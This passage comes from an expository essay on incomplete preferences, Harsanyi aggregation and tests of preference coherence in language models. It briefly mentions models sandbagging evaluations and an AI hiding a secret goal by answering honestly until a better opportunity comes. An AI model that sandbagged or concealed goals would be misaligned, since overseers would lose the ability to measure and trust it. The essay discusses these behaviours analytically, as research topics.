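The robot also has no preference between the high street and the bridge, or between the high street and the towpath. But a coin toss between the bridge and the towpath has an expected utility of 6 for speed and 6 for charge, so the robot prefers the coin toss to the high street.

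In general, if $U$ is a set of utility functions, the robot's preferences between lotteries $X$ and $Y$ follow the rule

$$X \succeq Y \iff \mathbb{E}_X[u] \ge \mathbb{E}_Y[u] \ \text{ for every } u \text{ in } U.$$

Dubra and colleagues prove that preferences have a representation of this form if they satisfy the standard axioms other than completeness. For a finite set of outcomes, *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences* (Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, 2015) lists these axioms as reflexivity (every lottery is at least as good as itself), transitivity, independence, and a slightly stronger form of continuity. The preferences are complete exactly when a single utility function is enough to represent them.

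*Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (Leonetti, 2022) proves a similar result for lotteries with finitely many possible prizes. The result holds when the prizes come from a countable set but can fail when the set is uncountable. Leonetti interprets the rule as unanimity among a family of complete rankings. For example, a single buyer might rank cars separately by price, fuel efficiency, safety and style.

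These theorems don't show that the agent has separate parts. We could add the average of speed and charge as a third function for the robot without changing any of its preferences, because any option that scores higher on both speed and charge also scores higher on their average. The preferences therefore don't determine whether the robot has two "members" or three.

### Committees and contracts

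Wentworth once proposed viewing any inexploitable system with incomplete preferences as a committee of utility maximisers, each with a veto. His main example was a financial market whose traders accept only trades that benefit them. He argued that nobody can money-pump such a market, even though no single utility function describes it.

He later changed his mind. We have already seen his and Lorell's argument in *Why Not Subagents?* that an agent with gaps would do better to fill them. The members of a committee can do this by signing a contract to give up some of their vetoes. Wentworth and Lorell's example is a pair, John and David, who share a pizza and swap it only if both prefer the new one. These are their utilities for three of the toppings:

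| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni through anchovy.

Suppose John and David are equally likely to start with mushroom or anchovy, and then get one offer. They are offered anchovy if they have mushroom, and pepperoni if they have anchovy. If each can veto a trade, they keep what they have, which gives David an expected utility of 2 and John 1.5. If they sign a contract to give up both vetoes, they end with anchovy or pepperoni with equal probability, which raises David's expected utility to 2.5 and John's to 2.

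The contract doesn't always benefit both of them. If they start with anchovy three times in four, giving up both vetoes lowers David's expected utility from 2.5 to 2.25. They can solve this by drawing lots when they sign, so that David gives up his veto with probability only one third. They then end with anchovy three times in four, as before, but the rest of the time they have pepperoni instead of mushroom, which raises each one's expected utility by 0.25.

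Wentworth and Lorell conclude that incomplete preferences of this kind are unstable, because the members have an incentive to replace them with preferences that a utility function can represent. They describe their argument as a simple presentation of the idea, not a fully rigorous proof. It assumes that the members can make binding contracts, that negotiations don't break down, and that both members expect the same offers. If David and John disagree about how often someone will offer them pepperoni, there may be no contract that appeals to both, although they might be able to bet instead.

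Thornley replies that the loss comes from the veto rule, under which John and David consider only the next swap, and not from the gaps. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* calls an agent unexploitable if its preferences never force it into a sure loss, and opportunistic if it also never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. The veto rule makes John and David unexploitable but not opportunistic. If they compared whole plans, as Petersen's agent does, they would accept either offer in the first example without a contract.

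Wentworth objects that an agent can think ahead and still not know which offers will come. Thornley answers that the agent can treat the chance of a later offer as a lottery and compare that with what it has now. He also points out that agents that can't think ahead won't notice what they missed, so they have no reason to change. Someone with more foresight, such as a designer, would have to change them. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a designer, evolution or a training process might do this. Their argument gives designers a good reason to fill gaps in the preferences of agents that consider only one trade at a time.

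A committee can also look like a single maximiser for a mathematical reason. Suppose its members choose a plan, and no other plan, including random mixtures of plans, is at least as good for all of them and better for some. Then the chosen plan always maximises some weighted sum of the members' utilities. But the committee's preferences may allow many such plans, each with different weights.

### Harsanyi's theorem

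In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that a group must use a weighted sum if it satisfies two conditions. First, the group and all its members have preferences over lotteries that satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Second, whenever every member ranks one lottery at least as high as another, so does the group. As Danan and colleagues state the theorem, the group's utility function is then

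$$u_0 = \sum_i \theta_i\,u_i + \gamma,$$

where $u_i$ is the utility function of member $i$, the weights $\theta_i$ are not negative, and $\gamma$ is a constant that makes no difference to the group's preferences.

The second condition implies that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its members are. The group's expected utility therefore depends only on its members' expected utilities. When we mix two lotteries, the expected utilities of the group and its members all mix in the same proportion, so the group's expected utility must be a weighted sum of its members' expected utilities plus a constant.

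The theorem doesn't determine the weights. If our robot gives speed and charge a weight of 1 each, the bridge and the towpath both score 12 and the high street scores 10. But the scale of each utility function is arbitrary. If we double every number in the charge column, the towpath scores 22 and the bridge 14. So we can't treat the two goals equally just by giving them equal weights. We also need some way to compare a unit on one utility scale with a unit on the other.

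Danan and colleagues extend the theorem to incomplete preferences. The group then has a set of utility functions, each a weighted sum of one function from each member's set. One version of the result needs an extra technical condition. A group's preferences can be complete even if every member's are incomplete, and the reverse is also possible.

The theorem assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Danan and colleagues cite a series of results showing that this kind of aggregation is generally impossible when members have different beliefs. To see why, suppose the robot can recharge beside the bridge while waiting for it to open. An open bridge is worth 10 for speed and 0 for charge, and a closed bridge is worth the reverse. The speed module gives the bridge a 0.9 chance of being open, and the charge module gives it a 0.1 chance. Each module therefore expects a utility of 9 from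 the bridge. If the high street is worth 8 to each, both prefer the bridge.

But if the robot weights the two goals equally, the bridge scores a total of 10 whether it is open or closed, and the high street scores 16. The robot will therefore take the high street whatever probability it assigns to the bridge being open, even though both modules prefer the bridge. This may be sensible, since the modules prefer the same route only because they disagree about how likely the bridge is to be open.

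### Alternatives to a weighted sum

Another way to combine goals is to give one absolute priority and use the others only to break ties. The resulting preferences can satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence, but they violate continuity. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* proposes this for AI systems that people need to be able to switch off. Obeying a shutdown instruction would take priority over the system's other tasks, so no amount of success at those tasks could justify ignoring the instruction.

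In 2025 Ngo argued that combining agents into an expected utility maximiser is too rigid. He proposed instead modelling agents as coalitions whose members decide through incentive-compatible procedures, in which no member can gain by misrepresenting its preferences.

When two clinics need the last box of gloves, a robot that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities will always give the box to the same clinic if that clinic's need counts even slightly more. A coalition might prefer to toss a coin, because that gives each clinic a fair chance. No expected utility maximiser can prefer the coin toss to both certain outcomes, because the expected utility of the toss is the average of their utilities.

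A weighted sum also gives members a reason to exaggerate. With equal weights and the original numbers, the bridge and the towpath tie at 12. If the speed module reports a value of 20 for the bridge instead of 10, the bridge wins with 22.

The modules could avoid this by drawing lots to decide which one chooses the route. Neither would then have a reason to lie, and each would have an expected utility of 6. But suppose a tunnel opens that is worth 9 to each. Both modules would prefer the tunnel to drawing lots, yet the winner of the draw would still choose the bridge or the towpath.

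Harsanyi's theorem holds for groups that meet its conditions. Coalitional agency is a research proposal, and Ngo has no theorem showing that capable agents must be coalitions or which procedure they would use.

A coalition also needs a rule about when to reopen a decision. If the robot's modules draw lots for the route once per trip, the robot will reach the clinic. If they draw again at every junction, it may keep turning back and so lack unity of purpose, even though every draw was fair.

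## How coherence is measured in language models

Researchers can't inspect a language model's preferences directly, as we could with the delivery robot's ranking of routes, so they usually ask the model to choose between two options, repeat this thousands of times, and look for a pattern in the answers. These tests mainly measure axiomatic coherence. A few newer tests check whether a model's choices influence its other behavior, and whether it fails in the same way each time it attempts a task.

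### One scale for many choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, collected 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed pairs of these to 23 language models and asked each model which outcome it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated each pair several times, in both orders, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

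They then tried to explain all of a model's choices with one scale of utility. Since models don't always give the same answer, the scale has to allow for noise. Mazeika and colleagues suppose that each time an outcome $x$ comes up, the model draws its utility from a normal distribution with mean $\mu_x$ and variance $\sigma_x^2$, and chooses the outcome with the higher draw. To find how often it chooses $x$ over $y$, we divide the gap between their means by the standard deviation of the gap between the draws:

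$$z = \frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}.$$

The model then chooses $x$ with the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. If a parrot has a mean of 1, a kayak has a mean of 0, and both have a variance of 0.5, the model chooses the parrot 84 per cent of the time.

The scale fitted larger models better than smaller ones, and larger models also had fewer cycles in their preferences. Mazeika and colleagues sampled sets of three outcomes and found cycles in the largest models' preferences less than 1 per cent of the time. A model that answered at random would produce cycles a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible sets of answers are cyclic. The low rate is good evidence that large models come close to satisfying transitivity, at least over outcomes like these.

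Choices between guaranteed outcomes can't test continuity or independence, which concern lotteries. Mazeika and colleagues look at lotteries separately. Such choices can't test completeness either, although Mazeika and colleagues report that larger models' preferences are more complete.

### Why forced choice can't detect gaps

Their evidence for completeness, which they call a proxy, is that larger models choose more decisively, and more consistently when the wording changes. But an agent can be decisive without having complete preferences, or the reverse. An agent that is indifferent between two options satisfies completeness, even if it chooses each of them half the time. And an agent with a preferential gap between two options could still be decisive if it always took whichever comes first in the alphabet.

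The woman in the earlier example has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a wedding album. If she must answer "A" or "B", her answer can't reveal this gap in her preferences, because neither option lets her report it. And if preferences are just dispositions to choose, she has no such gap, and nobody can fail the test for completeness.

We could get some evidence of gaps by adding a dollar to the egg, as before. A model with a gap might almost always choose the improved egg over the original, yet choose each of them over the album about half the time. The scale above could also fit this pattern without a gap, by giving the album a very large variance, so that it wins about half its comparisons with either version of the egg. To rule this out, we would have to add a dollar to the album too. If the model almost always chooses the improved album over the original, the album's variance can't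 be that large.

### When the order of the options matters

A model can state a preference without having to act on it, so in *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made models carry out the tasks they chose. They tested 20 models from ten providers. In one experiment, a model saw two Quora-style questions, chose one and answered it. The 200 questions fell into ten categories, such as explaining a concept or giving relationship advice. The experiment used 900 pairs, which contain 2,400 sets of three questions where a model's choices could form a cycle (A over B, B over C, and C over A).

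More capable models had fewer cycles. The correlation between a model's score on an intelligence index and the logarithm of its cycle rate was −0.67. More capable models also had stronger preferences, with a correlation of 0.51.

Some of this may come from position bias, a tendency to choose the first option, or the second, regardless of what it is. Wang and colleagues put the options in a random order, so a model that always chooses the first one is picking between questions at random and will have as many cycles as one that tosses a coin. Llama 3.3 70B came close to this in a similar experiment with occupational tasks, where putting a task first multiplied the odds that the model would choose it by 257.

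When Wang and colleagues removed the six models with a strong position bias on the Quora questions, the correlation weakened to −0.60. The rank correlation fell to −0.43, which could easily be chance with 14 models. For the occupational tasks, removing the biased models left a correlation of −0.25, which is little evidence of any trend.

Wang and colleagues prefer the results with all 20 models, because they consider choices that depend on a task's position incoherent, whatever the cause. That is reasonable if we want to know whether one utility function over tasks describes a model's behaviour. But a biased model may still have a stable ranking of tasks, which we could find by showing it each pair in both orders. And if we let utility depend on position as well as content, always choosing the first option is coherent. The result depends on how we describe the outcomes, as it did for the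 traveller who paid for a round trip.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, measured position bias separately from other inconsistencies. They asked 12 models to choose between investment portfolios, each with a stated average return and standard deviation. The models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. For seven of the models, Buchanan and Foster could read the exact probability of each answer from the model's internal scores. They then calculated six indices, all between 0 and 1:

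| Index | What a score of 1 means | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The answer is always one of the options | 0.758–1.000 |
| Reflexivity | Two identical portfolios are equally likely to win | 0.000–0.836 |
| Monotonicity | A portfolio with a higher return and lower risk is more likely to win | 1.000 |
| Transitivity | A chain of two preferences always agrees with the third | 0.857–1.000 |
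| Continuity | Between a better and a worse portfolio, there is one as good as a given third | 1.000 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Adding a clearly worse portfolio doesn't change the relative odds of the other two | 0.122–0.920 |

Some of these names are misleading to readers who know the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Completeness here only means that the model answers the question, so a model with many preferential gaps could score 1. The last index is about adding options to a menu, whereas the independence axiom is about mixing lotteries.

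Several models scored close to zero on reflexivity. For comparison, a model that chooses the first of two identical portfolios 90 per cent of the time scores 0.2. Gemma 4 31B had the lowest score on the last index, 0.122. A model would get this score if adding a clearly worse portfolio changed the odds between the other two by a factor of about 15.

Transitivity is nevertheless high, partly because Buchanan and Foster average each comparison over both orders of the options before testing for transitivity, which cancels the position bias. They conclude that the models' rankings are fairly stable, but that the strength of their preferences depends on how the options are presented. This matters most when two options are close in value, because a small shift in preference can then reverse the choice.

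In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested models for completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence, and found that they satisfied these axioms more often with reasoning turned on. They also tried to induce emotions, either by describing a feeling in the prompt or by altering the model's internal activations. Both methods slightly reduced the models' consistency, but sometimes had a much larger effect on their preferences. For example, prompts that described mild fear made models refuse every gamble. Refusing every gamble can be a coherent policy, but if a model does so only when the prompt mentions fear, its preferences depend on how it is prompted.

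### One ranking or several

If a model chooses a kayak over a parrot 80 per cent of the time, and a parrot over a mug 70 per cent of the time, how often should it choose the kayak over the mug? Avoiding a cycle only requires it to do so at least half the time. A stricter condition, strong stochastic transitivity, requires at least 80 per cent. If $p_{ij}$ is the probability of choosing $i$ over $j$, the condition is

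$$p_{ij} \ge \tfrac12 \ \text{ and } \ p_{jk} \ge \tfrac12 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p_{ik} \ge \max(p_{ij},\,p_{jk}).$$

The condition holds whenever each option has a fixed utility and the model adds independent noise from the same distribution to each. The kayak's utility then exceeds the mug's by at least as much as it exceeds the parrot's, so the noise is no more likely to reverse the order of the kayak and the mug than that of the kayak and the parrot.

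Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this condition on seven models with downloadable weights. The models compared 50 items on each of four subjects, choosing which of two people a driverless car should sacrifice, which joke is funnier, which city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life. Chawla and colleagues asked about every pair in both orders, with four versions of the instructions and random labels. They measured how far each model's answers fell short of the condition on average, and compared this with answers simulated from a single ranking with noise.

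For nearly every model and subject, the shortfall was larger than a single ranking with independent noise would explain. This was also true within each version of the instructions and each order of the options, so position bias can't fully explain it. One model, GPT-OSS 20B, usually sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

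These results may seem to conflict with the good fit of a single scale, but a model can violate strong stochastic transitivity and still be easy to predict. Suppose that a model has two rankings and draws one of them for each answer. It ranks three options in the order A, B, C with probability 0.95, and C, A, B with probability 0.05. It therefore chooses:

- A over B every time;
- B over C 95 per cent of the time;
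- A over C 95 per cent of the time.

The model fails the condition, which requires it to choose A over C every time. But if we assume it always ranks the options A, B, C, we will predict about 97 per cent of its answers correctly. Predictive accuracy depends mostly on which option the model usually chooses, while the condition also restricts how often the model chooses it.

The test also assumes that every option is equally noisy, whereas the scale used by Mazeika and colleagues allows the noise to vary between options. Suppose A has a mean utility of 2 and a standard deviation of 4, while B and C have means of 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.3. The model will choose B over C 99 per cent of the time but A over C only 69 per cent of the time, which violates the condition even though all three options are on a single scale. Most of what Chawla and colleagues found could therefore be compatible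 with such a scale, except the cycle involving the athlete, because the option with the higher mean is always chosen more than half the time.

Chawla and colleagues explain the violations by supposing that a model has several rankings and draws one for each answer, as in the example above. Agents with a multi-utility representation also have several rankings, but act only when all of them agree. Chawla and colleagues estimated how many rankings each model uses, counting a rarely used ranking as a fraction of one. For the driverless car, the estimates ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. In most cases, assuming several rankings predicted new choices at least as well as assuming one.

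This can't be the full explanation, because a single ranking with this kind of noise can't violate the condition. Gemma 4 31B's choices about the driverless car violate it by more than chance would allow, yet the method finds only one ranking behind them. OLMo 3 7B has one ranking of half-lives and some of the largest violations of all. Chawla and colleagues mention that a model might compare options on several dimensions, or that its noise might not be independent. Preferential gaps are another possibility. If a model almost always prefers the improved egg to the original, but chooses each of them over the album half the time, it violates strong stochastic transitivity.

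Some of the inconsistency is about facts. Denver is the 19th largest city in the United States, but DeepSeek-R1 14B puts it 41st in its most common ranking and third in two others, which together account for 41 per cent of its answers. The model seems to have inconsistent beliefs about Denver, which is a different problem from having inconsistent values.

### Whether models act on their preferences

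Even a perfect ranking might show only how a model answers questions about rankings. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they prefer.

Zhou and Ackerman first had seven models choose between outcomes of four kinds. Three kinds involved saving a number of lives, either of followers of a particular religion, people of a particular nationality or animals of a particular species. The fourth was government policies. The researchers fitted a scale for each model and each kind of outcome, and used it to predict choices left out of the fitting. The predictions were right 94.4 per cent of the time on average, and at least 88.9 per cent in every case.

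The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. For each task, a model wrote one entry for an outcome from the top third of its ranking and another for an outcome from the bottom third. Three other language models, which had no information about the prizes, judged which entry was better.

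| What Zhou and Ackerman compared | How often the first entry won |
|---|---|
| A preferred prize with a less preferred one | 51.2% |
| An instruction to make a strong effort with no such instruction | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class essayist" (or translator, etc.) with "You are a skilled essayist" | 61.2% |
| A harmful prize with no prize | 40.5% |

The preferred prizes made no detectable difference to the quality of the models' work. The confidence interval for the first row runs from 48.7 to 53.6 per cent, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. The other rows show that the models could produce better and worse work, and that the judges could detect the difference.

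An expected utility maximiser might also write equally good entries for both prizes, since it should do its best in either case if it values both outcomes and effort has no downside for it. But these models weren't doing their best. In the effort comparison, both prompts offered to fund care at a children's hospital, and the model still did better work when told to try harder.

The models may not have believed that any sponsor existed, though the harmful prizes did affect their work. Developers had probably trained the models to avoid those prizes, so the effect may come from that training rather than from a ranking of outcomes. The most natural conclusion is that a model can have an orderly ranking of outcomes that doesn't function as a set of goals, at least when the outcomes appear as prizes. This conclusion is a problem for anyone who infers from a model's axiomatic coherence that it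 has internal states that function as goals.

### Performance compared with ability

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* tests whether a model pursues a goal by comparing its performance with what its measured abilities allow.

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from blocks of unknown height. We separately test how accurately it measures blocks and how well it follows a stacking plan, and calculate from the results that it should be able to build a tower 80 centimetres high. If it measures each block once, carelessly, and builds a tower of 60 centimetres, it has fallen short of its ability. A weaker model that builds a tower of 60 centimetres, the highest it can manage, is more goal-directed in this sense.

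*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* applied this idea to four main tasks and found that most models were not fully goal-directed. Because the researchers supply the goal, the method avoids the difficulty of searching for a utility function that fits the behaviour, as maximum entropy goal-directedness may require, but it can't discover goals of the model's own.

The measure also depends on models performing as well as they can. Arghal and colleagues point to evidence of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse during an evaluation. If a model sandbagged only in the ability tests, we would underestimate its ability and overestimate its goal-directedness.

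Low scores are indirect evidence about whether a model has a unified purpose. A model that keeps switching plans will perform below its abilities, but so will one that makes a modest effort and stops. We would have to look at what the model did to tell them apart.

### Mistakes across repeated runs

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) gave models the same task many times to test whether they failed in the same way each time. A model that keeps making the same mistake might be pursuing the wrong goal, but this seems less likely if its mistakes vary from run to run.

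They divide a model's average error into two parts. Bias is how far its average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from that average. In symbols,

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance},$$

and for a set of questions $q_i$, the measure is

$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{variance}(q_i)}{\sum_i \text{error}(q_i)}.$$

It is 0 if every mistake is perfectly consistent and 1 if the average answer is always right.

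The simplest case is one question with two options. Score an answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and suppose that the model is right with probability $a$. With squared error, we get

$$\text{error} = 1-a, \qquad \text{bias}^2 = (1-a)^2, \qquad \text{variance} = a(1-a).$$

Dividing the variance by the error leaves $a$. The error-incoherence is therefore the same number as the model's accuracy. A model that is right nine times in ten scores 0.9, and one that is right once in ten scores 0.1. (If the model is always right, there is no error to divide and the measure is undefined.)

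The measure is more informative for a set of questions. Two models can each get 90 per cent of their answers right on ten two-option questions but have different error-incoherence. If one is always right about nine questions and always wrong about the tenth, it scores 0. If the other has a 90 per cent chance of being right on each question, it scores 0.9. With more than two options, the score also depends on whether the model makes the same mistake each time. A model that is never right on a four-option question scores 0 if it always gives the same wrong answer, and one third if it chooses evenly among the three wrong answers.

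Hägele and colleagues' main results for multiple-choice questions use a measure of error based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, but they report similar patterns with squared error. They used questions on science and general knowledge, programming problems, and questions about a model's attitudes to safety. For programming, the error depends on which automatic tests a model's code passes. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

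Hägele and colleagues' clearest finding is that error-incoherence is higher on questions where models reason for longer or take more actions. These questions are also harder, but the arithmetic above doesn't explain the result, because in the two-option case lower accuracy means lower error-incoherence. They also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Accuracy was similar, but the longer attempts had higher error-incoherence.

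This doesn't show that reasoning for longer makes models less consistent. A model may reason for longer when it is unsure, or some answers may need a longer argument to seem plausible. When Hägele and colleagues told models to reason for longer, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers reduced it more reliably, because the average of $E$ independent answers has $1/E$ of the variance and the same bias. An agent usually can't average its actions, since it can't undo the first one and try again.

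The results for model size are mixed. As the Qwen3 models get larger, their error-incoherence falls on easy questions and tends to rise on the hardest, though that trend is noisy. The larger models were also more accurate on the hardest questions, so the link between accuracy and the measure might explain part of the rise. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks had less bias and less variance, but bias fell faster.

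Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, its failures will probably look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. RobertM's essay *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* disputes this. Its best argument is that the paper's measure, error-incoherence, is the proportion of a model's error that comes from variance. If a model has very little variance and even less bias, almost all its error is variance, but it may still be extremely capable and pursue its aims very effectively. A broken model that gives the same answer to everything has an error-incoherence of zero.

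RobertM also objects that a small network can have a large bias because it lacks ability rather than because it has the wrong goal. Measuring abilities separately, as in the tower example, would help with this. He also reads most of the results as showing that larger models are equally coherent or more so. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers, replied that two of the three main comparisons show larger models to be less coherent, but agreed that the relationship with size is complex. He considers the relationship with length much more robust, which seems right.

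Another of the researchers accepted that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The paper now uses "error-incoherence". *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that even this term is too broad, because at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies contribute to error-incoherence.

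RobertM and Sohl-Dickstein also disagree about deception. RobertM thinks the paper assumes that AI systems won't secretly pursue their own goals. Sohl-Dickstein answers that such a system would consistently bring about an outcome we don't want, so its failures would count as bias. This is true only if the tests include situations where the system acts on its secret goal. If it answers science questions honestly while waiting for a better opportunity, its answers won't reveal the goal.

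Error-incoherence also differs from a lack of unity of purpose. Suppose the delivery robot turns back to recharge at the same junction every day and never reaches the clinic. Its actions undo each other, but it fails in the same way each time, so its error is all bias. Now suppose the robot picks a random destination each morning and drives straight there. If the destinations are scattered evenly around the clinic, its average destination is the clinic, and if we measure error by squared distance, its error is all variance. Yet each day it pursues a single wrong goal very efficiently. Sohl-Dickstein's reply to RobertM suggests why the variance could still be reassuring, since several such robots would be unlikely to pursue the same wrong goal. This is less reassuring if one robot can do serious damage by itself.
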